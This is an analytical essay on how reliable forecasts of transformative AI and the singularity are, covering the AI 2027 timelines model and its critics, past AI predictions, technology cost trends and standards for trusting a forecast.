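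One reply is that computation, unlike wattage, has been a main cause of progress in AI, since neural networks improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more of it. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, also replied that he used the anchors mainly to set rough bounds, not to find a particular year. Chalmers's argument from evolution, for example, would make 10^41 operations a rough upper bound. These replies give some support to a forecast of transformative AI this century, but much less to the date 2052, which depends on how Cotra weighted the anchors.

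### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence. To support the scenario's dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company would have a "superhuman coder". A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of an AI system as it has research engineers, with each copy completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

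Their first method extends the trend in METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures for different periods. Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each takes 10% more. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The model also assumes that progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

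The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human on it, then how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between such tests and real work. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the gaps. The table gives median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024.

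| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Excluding the first row, Lifland's medians add up to about 25 months, Jurkovic's to 17 and FutureSearch's to 62. The second method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three used the same structure and had access to the same data, so the differences come from their judgement.

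*Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, argues that this way of forecasting has a poor record because people discover new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A reply printed with the objection accepts chess as an example, but says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a superhuman coder would need. The last row of the table allows for such surprises, but nobody can measure how large that allowance should be.

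The program produces a range of dates by drawing a random value for each uncertain input, calculating the date and repeating this thousands of times. For most gaps, the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the forecaster's 80% interval. Lifland's interval for working without feedback ran from 0.8 to 45 months, so its median is 6 months. More runs would smooth the distribution of dates, but they would not make the interval he guessed more accurate.

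Sampling can also make the median date earlier when the forecaster has only become less certain. Suppose that nearly all the runs in which doublings get faster end before nearly all the others. They make up the earliest 45% of dates, so the overall median falls at about the 11th percentile of the runs with a constant doubling time. Widening the intervals for these constant-doubling runs would then make the overall median earlier.

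### titotal's objections and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The team replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's main target was the curve with ever faster doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

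The curve therefore goes to infinity around December 2028, however long a horizon the superhuman coder needs. Shortly before then, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, and titotal asked what could cause such a jump.

The team replied that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. If such a system is ever built, horizons must eventually grow faster than any exponential. Long tasks also depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should need less progress than doubling it from one minute to two. The team conceded that its original reasoning was underdeveloped, but said it should have given this curve a probability of more than 45%.

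This is a reasonable argument for a pole at some date, but it does not establish that doublings start getting faster at 15 minutes, or how much faster they get. Lifland tried to estimate the rate from his own experience of coding. His comparison of tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, while his comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. Applied from the start, 7% would put the pole in mid-2030 and 30% in June 2026. He used a median of 8% in the next model, partly because 30% fitted past data poorly.

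Another objection was that the starting horizon hardly affects the result. It does not appear in the 45-month calculation. When a Reddit user replaced 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The team answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. For example, a start of 7.5 minutes should have a first doubling time of five months, which would move the pole five months later. This is a sensible way to use the curve, but the original program did not make the adjustment. It also treated the 15 minutes as exact, despite METR's wide error margins.

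titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it described the past badly. It implied that AI tools had made research slower in 2022, and the curve with faster doublings missed METR's measurements of older models. The team traced much of this to a programming error. Lifland expected AI to multiply the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. Halfway there, the program used a multiplier of 3.06 when he had intended 1.87. Correcting this moved the median date back by nine months. It also made the curve fit the past much better, though the *Response* admits that the good fit was largely luck.

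Even a good fit would not have shown which curve was right. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that matched METR's data almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months for that year. The team agreed that many curves fit and said it relied more on its conceptual arguments. Lifland's 45% is therefore a judgement about those arguments, and running the simulation adds no evidence for it.

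Some of the published material also made the model look more closely tied to data than it was. The team had fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best human in 2026. The simulation did not use this result directly, because each forecaster entered his own interval. The scenario's website also showed a curve of time horizons that the model had not produced. The curve was a simplified illustration in which each doubling was meant to take 15% less time than the last, but because of another programming error, even the illustration was wrong. Members of the team had cited new AI systems close to this curve as modest evidence for their forecast.

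The team apologised for the graph and labelled it more clearly. It argued that the model's own central path was lower in 2025, so plotting that path would have made the new systems look like stronger evidence for early dates. That may be right, but a match with a separately drawn curve did not test the model.

### One guess against all the data

A simplified version of the first method shows how much the date depends on judgement. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, assumes a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, and requires a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the starting value, which takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, so the date is April 2031. The table shows how the date changes with the inputs, leaving out any speed-up from AI research. The range for the starting horizon is illustrative, and the others come from METR's and Lifland's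 figures.

| Input | Basis | Range | Resulting dates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | Data | 30 to 7.5 minutes | December 2030 to September 2031 | 9 months |
| Doubling time | Data | 3.5 to 7 months | December 2029 to September 2034 | 57 months |
| Both of the above | Data | As above | September 2029 to April 2035 | 67 months |
| Required horizon | Judgement | 1 month to 1,200 years | September 2028 to November 2033 | 62 months |
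| Change in time from one doubling to the next | Judgement | 10% less to 10% more | April 2028 to March 2039 | 131 months |

The last input moves the date by almost eleven years, about twice as much as the two measured inputs combined. Lifland considered slowing growth unlikely, and if that case is excluded, the difference falls to three years, between April 2028 and April 2031. But he gave the two remaining cases equal weight, so choosing between them is still a guess that moves the date by three years.

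### How the dates changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change took better account of diminishing returns to research and delayed the first method's median by 13 months. Together, the revisions and the later correction of the programming error moved his median from August 2027 to November 2029, and hardly any of this 27-month change came from new measurements of AI. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

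The team published a new model on 31 December 2025, which gave later dates overall than the original. It covers the automation of coding, then of the judgement needed to choose research projects, and finally an intelligence explosion. Its forecasts still depended heavily on the assumption about faster doublings. One user reported that removing it, so that each doubling required the same increase in effective computing power, moved the forecast date for the automation of coding back to 2042.

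*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's dates moved slightly earlier again in 2026 and that the team became somewhat more confident in them. The new model's milestone is an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition does not require a 30-fold speed advantage, so dates for it are not directly comparable with those from April 2025.

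The team also graded the scenario against events and found that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, which it later revised to "more like 75%". In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75%, in about November 2027.

These grades show that the early part of the scenario was too fast, but they do not test the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. By February 2026, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would have raised the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to about 82, while doublings that each took 10% less time than the one before would have raised it to 95. METR's estimate for the best model that month was about 70 minutes, with a margin of error too wide to distinguish between the two. The grades also provide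 little evidence about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, most of which come later in the scenario. The team graded its own forecast, so its choice of which predictions to count and how to average them could have affected the result.

The grades also do not test the simulation directly, because the team did not use it to generate the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, first chose 2027 because it was his own median. He and his colleagues then developed the scenario and the model in parallel, and used the model mainly to check that the date was plausible.

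### Is a weak model better than none?

titotal advised people not to base important decisions on models with so little support, and to prefer plans that would work under very different timelines. The team replied that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast, for instance when they decide whether a law degree will pay off before AI can do the work. The team considered intuition combined with a model better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* similarly praised titotal's technical analysis but found the philosophical conclusions too confident.

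The history of the *AI 2027* model partly supports this defence. titotal found the nine-month error because the team had published its program, and no reader could have found such an error in an unexplained hunch. Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, also moved his median from 2027 to 2028, largely because of the modelling. A simulation contains no more information about the world than its inputs do, but it can show forecasters that their beliefs about those inputs are inconsistent with the date they expect.

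Publishing the calculations behind a forecast does not help readers who see only the graphs. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth was much lower in countries with public debt above 90% of national output, and politicians cited the finding to support austerity. Three years later, other economists obtained the spreadsheet and found a coding error and questionable choices about which data to include and how to weight them. Publishing a calculation lets others find such errors, but people may act on the result first. In December 2025, eight months after publication, the *AI 2027* team added a disclaimer that its forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

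An explicit model makes mistakes and points of disagreement easier to find than an unstated intuition does. It is better evidence for a date only to the extent that data determine its most important inputs. In the *AI 2027* model, these were the shape of the growth curve, the horizon a superhuman coder would need and the size of the gaps, and its authors had to estimate all three largely by judgement.

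## How accurate have past forecasts of each kind been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of the singularity against the event. Researchers have instead scored similar forecasts, including dates for human-level AI, predictions about everyday technology, and trends in the cost of manufactured goods. The cost forecasts have been the most accurate, but costs were also the easiest to forecast.

### Dates for human-level AI

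*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-level abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group of experts. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged. For phrases such as "during this century", he used his own judgement.

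This procedure makes vague predictions comparable, but it changes what some people claimed. For example, Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 would become 2017, which would count as a failed forecast even though his range has several years left.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the predictions were poor, although only 15 had failed by then and most of the others had not come due. Their main evidence was that experts disagreed, often by fifty years. When two dates are that far apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. Research on expertise also gave them reason to expect poor results, because people forecast best when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years must wait most of a career to find out.

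Their best-known finding was that predictions clustered about twenty years ahead. Among experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 (39%) among non-experts. One explanation is that people choose a date close enough to make their work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against a rival theory that people expect AI at the end of their own lives.

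The 15 failed predictions showed a similar pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that newer predictions might share the same errors. This comparison is weak because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could count as failures, so the failures were bound to be mostly short-range. A 1970 prediction of AI within 50 years, for example, could not yet have failed.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

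Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He thought the cluster still appeared in every group except "others", but called the data "incredibly sparse". The groups clearly differ, but the table cannot show which is most accurate. People who expect general intelligence soon may also be more likely to work on it.

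Published predictions may not represent the field either. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the 1970s suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. It covered about ten times as many people as the well-known public predictions from before 1980, but apparently counts as only one prediction in the collection. People who announce dates may therefore have a worse record than colleagues who don't.

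### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil gave assessors much more to score, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes the world of 2009 and 2019 in detail. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had nine volunteers rate 172 of the predictions for 2009 as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or "cannot decide". A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, rated them separately. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

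| Year predicted | Assessors | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own scores for 2009 were much higher, at 102 correct out of 108 by one count and 127 out of 147 by another. Part of the gap comes from vague wording, since people can disagree about when a technology has become "common". The way assessors divide the text also matters. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Counted as two statements, the first false and the second true, this prediction scores 50%, even though the second only limits the claim that failed. Splitting can also lower a score, because one wrong idea can be counted several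 times. All 34 volunteers agreed on only five statements about 2019, which they rated false, and all five concerned realistic virtual contact between people.

None of these scores has a baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance because many of the predictions were specific, but nobody had calculated how accurate chance guesses would be. The highest-scoring prediction for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue, which many people could have predicted.

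The year 2019 was evidently harder to predict than 2009. Excluding undecided ratings, the share of true or weakly true ratings falls from 48% for 2009 to 26% for 2019. Kurzweil reasoned from exponential growth in computing, but that growth does not determine which products people will want. He expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019. Both predictions were false that year and came true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. He did better when the event was clearly defined. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion in 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

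### Cost trends tested on the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They excluded any series with missing years or a change in its unit of measurement. They tested formulas by hindcasting, as Hanson did when he refitted his growth models to data up to 1900. Every forecast is a number for a particular year, so all of them can be scored.

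Moore's law and Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but its forecasts were calculated from actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. A formula from Nordhaus that combined the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

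Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is roughly

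K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend, which adds the same error every year.

Their example is solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. The previous 33 yearly changes gave a fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. For a forecast to 2030, τ is 17, so the expected squared error is

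0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) = 0.58

The square root is 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.1. In real data, a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, and Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises 0.76 to 1.03, or a factor of 2.8. The central forecast for 2030 is 15 cents per watt, and the range within two standard deviations of it is about 2 cents to $1.18.

In the same calculation, a factor of 2.8 takes about ten years at 10% a year, so a forecaster with 33 years of good data could predict the arrival of the 15-cent panel only to within about a decade either side of 2030. Dates remain uncertain even when progress is faster, because the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks.

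Farmer and Lafond tested the method with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five past yearly changes. Errors grew much as the formula predicts as the forecasts looked further ahead. They did not test the carry-over between years independently, because they had chosen its size to match these errors. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest ranges.

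Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies also helped their results. They began with 66 and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, but a forecaster in its early years could not have known to leave it out. Experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by about a factor of three for decades. Because Farmer and Lafond excluded it, their test does not show whether a fitted trend would have done better.

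### Why one event is different

Solar power's 33 yearly changes contain only one 17-year period with 16 years of data before it, which is too little to show how often a 17-year forecast goes wrong. Farmer and Lafond therefore used data from other technologies, assuming that all of them follow the same kind of random process, each with its own trend and its own K. Dividing each error by the technology's K puts beer, aluminium and transistors on one scale, so the histories of dozens of technologies can be combined to find how often an error of a given size occurs.

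A forecaster can add the cost of computing to this collection and estimate when a given amount of computation will cost a dollar. To turn that estimate into a date for a singularity, the forecaster must assume how much computation a singularity requires, and there are no past singularities to check that assumption against. The nearest precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Roodman's model, fitted to earlier data, underestimated growth during the industrial revolution.

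The cost data include sudden changes of trend, and the measured forecast errors reflect them. Farmer and Lafond found that these breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But the frequency of ordinary breaks is weak evidence about whether a break as deep as a singularity will occur.

The forecasts with a good record also came from exponential trends. Hyperbolas produced both the failed 1960 date and the failed poles that Valentin2026 derived from METR's time horizons, even though these curves were also fitted to data.

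### Comparing methods on old forecasts

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, reviewed old technology forecasts for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the method and the time horizon affected accuracy more than most other features of a forecast. Quantitative trends predicted timing better than opinions did. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, also favours models over expert judgement, but from only five case studies.

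Trend extrapolation may have done better than expert opinion partly because it was used on easier questions. People extrapolate a trend when they have a long series of measurements, and they often ask experts when they don't. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same questions.

Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) by commissioning a follow-up from the same researchers on forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but he found it hard to learn much from the results. Some forecasts were easy to check, such as one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Many others were too vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no level of accuracy. Another from that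 year was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. The internet met this description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The assessors found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to estimate the number from other years.

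Most forecasters also gave no probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. There is usually no baseline to show how hard the questions were, either. Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 analysis drew on the data collection that Mullins described, concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser did not find their model of random guessing convincing. Chance is much harder to define when someone must name the year of an invention than when a question has two possible answers.

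The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking experts questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. The longer-range forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, were less accurate than those one or two years ahead, though the decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, in which specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders.

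### From next year's benchmark to a distant date

Experts have recently underestimated AI on several measures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. In the institute's later panel, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but an AI system reached 33% on one set of problems. By contrast, the *AI 2027* scenario described faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

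A surprise like this should move a distant date, but how far depends on its cause, which one year's result cannot show. Suppose AI has moved one unit closer to some threshold in each of the past ten years and has 20 units left. Next year it moves two units. A forecaster who averages the latest ten years then expects 1.1 units a year and moves the date about two and a half years earlier, while one who thinks the pace has doubled for good moves it ten years earlier.

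Forecasts further ahead also have larger errors, even if the pace of progress stays the same. When the trend is estimated from five past changes, Farmer and Lafond's basic formula gives a typical error 20 years ahead about nine times as large as the error one year ahead. This estimate covers only error in forecasting the measured quantity, not uncertainty about how benchmark scores relate to a singularity.

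Failed short-range forecasts are therefore more informative than successful ones. A forecaster whose estimate for next year is far too low probably misunderstands the current pace of progress, which is a reason to doubt their later dates too, while one who gets next year right may still have chosen the wrong growth curve for later decades.

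## What standards should a forecast meet before people rely on it?

Someone who distrusts every date that nobody has fitted to data could defend that position with a short argument:

1. A forecast earns trust only by surviving a test against measurements.
2. A date that nobody has fitted to data has survived no such test.
3. An unfitted date has therefore earned no trust.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are too strong.

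The second premise is mistaken because fitting a curve to data does not test a forecast. The curve matches the data partly because the forecaster chose its parameters to make it match. A test compares the forecast with measurements that weren't used to make it. Pedersen's date of 18 July 2034 came from a fit and had not passed any test. The *AI 2027* scenario came mostly from judgement, but its predictions for 2025 could be checked against events.

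The first premise doesn't account for untested forecasts that deserve some trust because they rest on tested knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that researchers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, even though nobody has observed one. Researchers can use thousands of smaller impacts to work out how frequency falls as energy rises, and data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how much energy would darken the skies.

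A weaker rule avoids both problems. People should trust a forecast to the extent that the forecast, or the relations behind it, passed tests that it could have failed. A date can therefore earn some trust without a fitted model, and having one does not automatically make the date more trustworthy.

Evidence for a cause has to come from outside the fitted series, so a forecast can fit well or pass tests without it. Farmer and Lafond's cost trends passed many tests, although the model behind them does little to explain why costs fall. I. J. Good described a plausible cause for an intelligence explosion but offered no test. The 1960 population curve fitted the data closely, but there was little evidence for its proposed cause, human cooperation.

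### How heavy is the burden of proof?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the claim of an intelligence explosion needs strong evidence. The hypothesis requires AI's intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence, perhaps by as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. Thorstad calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before considering the specific evidence for it. It isn't enough for defenders to show that such growth is possible or has happened for a while, since world population also grew hyperbolically for a time.

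He gives four more reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Energy, money and the laws of physics also set limits. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

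The last reason depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess ratings, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders of the hypothesis to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. The following year, METR published such a measure, the time horizon, which depends on the choice of scale in the same way.

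Thorstad also examines an equation from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by the difficulty of adding one more unit of intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If difficulty instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity at a finite time. To support the second case, Bostrom supposed that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant, because the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

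That correction alone does not remove the pole. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three-million-fold, so the effort needed for each additional transistor still fell by a factor of more than 150,000. With these figures, the growth rate of intelligence in Bostrom's equation is proportional to roughly the 1.8th power of intelligence, and any power above 1 gives a pole. Thorstad's better objection is to using the number of transistors as a proxy for intelligence. The calculation applies to intelligence only if the two are proportional, which would mean that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

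Holden Karnofsky accepts that unlikely claims need more evidence, but he disputes how unlikely transformative AI is. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He then tried to turn the reaction "that's too wild" into starting probabilities. Davidson's estimate, based on the short history of AI research, is about 20% by 2100. For his larger claim, that this may be the most important century in history, Karnofsky put the starting chance for any one century at about 1 in 1,000 and his own estimate for this one at 15 to 30%.

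On these figures, the evidence about AI has to multiply the odds by eight, from 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) to 2 to 1 (a two-thirds chance). For the claim about the most important century, the evidence has to multiply the odds by roughly 180 to 430. Karnofsky acknowledged that this second claim still carried a burden of proof, which he thought other unusual features of the present could partly meet.

Karnofsky and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. AI could transform the world without its intelligence accelerating through many orders of magnitude, so someone could accept Karnofsky's dates for transformative AI and still agree with Thorstad that an intelligence explosion is improbable. Davidson's 20% is no help in choosing a starting probability for an explosion of that kind.

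Karnofsky also objects to very general scepticism. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and they would miss it if they habitually rejected every claim that sounds wild. This is a drawback of the habit, but it has to be weighed against the number of false alarms the habit prevents. The balance depends on how people would respond to an alarm.

### Three grounds for a probability

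According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with only three kinds of estimate. An inductive estimate is based on similar past cases, as when an insurer uses other drivers' accidents. A deductive estimate is based on a reliable model of the situation, and a subjective one on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor examined estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction and found no comparable past cases, no adequate theory, and subjective numbers that varied enormously.

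Their main example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The highest quarter of the experts' estimates were at least 100 times the lowest quarter of the superforecasters'. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few had changed their minds.

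A good record on other questions may not show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one who reported every probability correctly.

This problem applies less to forecasts of AI milestones, many of which have a substantial chance of happening within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a forecaster can build a useful record on such questions. The difficulty with these questions is usually how they define the milestone. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined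 parity by performance in graduate exams.

### Can a checklist identify a bad forecast?

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who research forecasting methods, tried to judge forecasts by their procedures instead of waiting for the outcome. (This Armstrong is not the Stuart Armstrong who collected predictions about AI.) In *Global Warming*, Green and Armstrong (2007) audited a chapter on climate models from that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They used a checklist of 140 principles drawn from forecasting research, such as keeping methods simple, comparing alternatives and measuring errors on data not used to build the model. They found enough information to rate the chapter on 89 principles and judged that it violated 72 of them.

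Green and Armstrong concluded that the forecasts were "the opinions of scientists transformed by mathematics". A similar complaint applies to the *AI 2027* model. But Green and Armstrong were the only raters, had helped to develop the auditing software, and took about an hour each to score the chapter. Their initial average scores were almost identical, at −1.37 and −1.35 on a scale from −2 to 2. By their own standards, this agreement is weak support for their ratings, since they warn that agreement among experts who work together is little evidence of accuracy.

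The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2007), in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, replied that Green and Armstrong had misunderstood the models they were scoring. They had marked the models down for a lack of tests on new data, although scientists had tested them on ancient climates and had predicted the effects of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in advance. The models also did not project temperature by extrapolating from past temperatures. Schmidt mocked the audit by scoring Green and Armstrong on six principles of his own, to make the point that such a number can look more scientific than it is. He gave their average as −1.66, but his scores actually average −1.33.

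Later measurements favoured the climate models. According to NASA, a team led by Zeke Hausfather compared 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007 with temperatures up to 2017, and ten closely matched. Schmidt co-wrote the study, but RealClimate (2019) noted that its data and code were public, so others could check it. Green and Armstrong had argued that claims of warming were no more credible than claims of cooling, and recommended giving more weight to a forecast of no change when uncertainty is high. The no-change forecast did worse than the models. One good match can still be luck, and RealClimate called the success of the most accurate early model, from 1972, somewhat fortuitous.

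A second audit led to the same dispute. In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, Armstrong, Green and Soon (2008) examined two US government reports and found that one had properly applied only 15% of the relevant principles and the other only 10%. In *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"*, Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues (2009) answered that the principles were too ambiguous and subjective for auditing scientific work. Both sides had a stake in the result. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, disclosed that Armstrong and his colleagues had begun the audit at the request of the State of Alaska, and several of the people who wrote the rebuttal had also written the audited reports.

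Many of the principles are sensible, and some would have caught errors in singularity forecasts. But adding up dozens of subjective ratings lets many minor faults outweigh a well-tested physical theory. A shorter list is easier to apply consistently, provided each item guards against an identifiable mistake.

### How much evidence does a decision need?

People who decline to forecast still have to make decisions, and those decisions imply views about how likely future events are. Suppose a government could spend $100 million on a contingency plan that would prevent $10 billion of losses if AI automated most office work within ten years. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of that automation is above 1%. A minister who rejects the plan because nobody can forecast AI acts as if the chance were below 1%.

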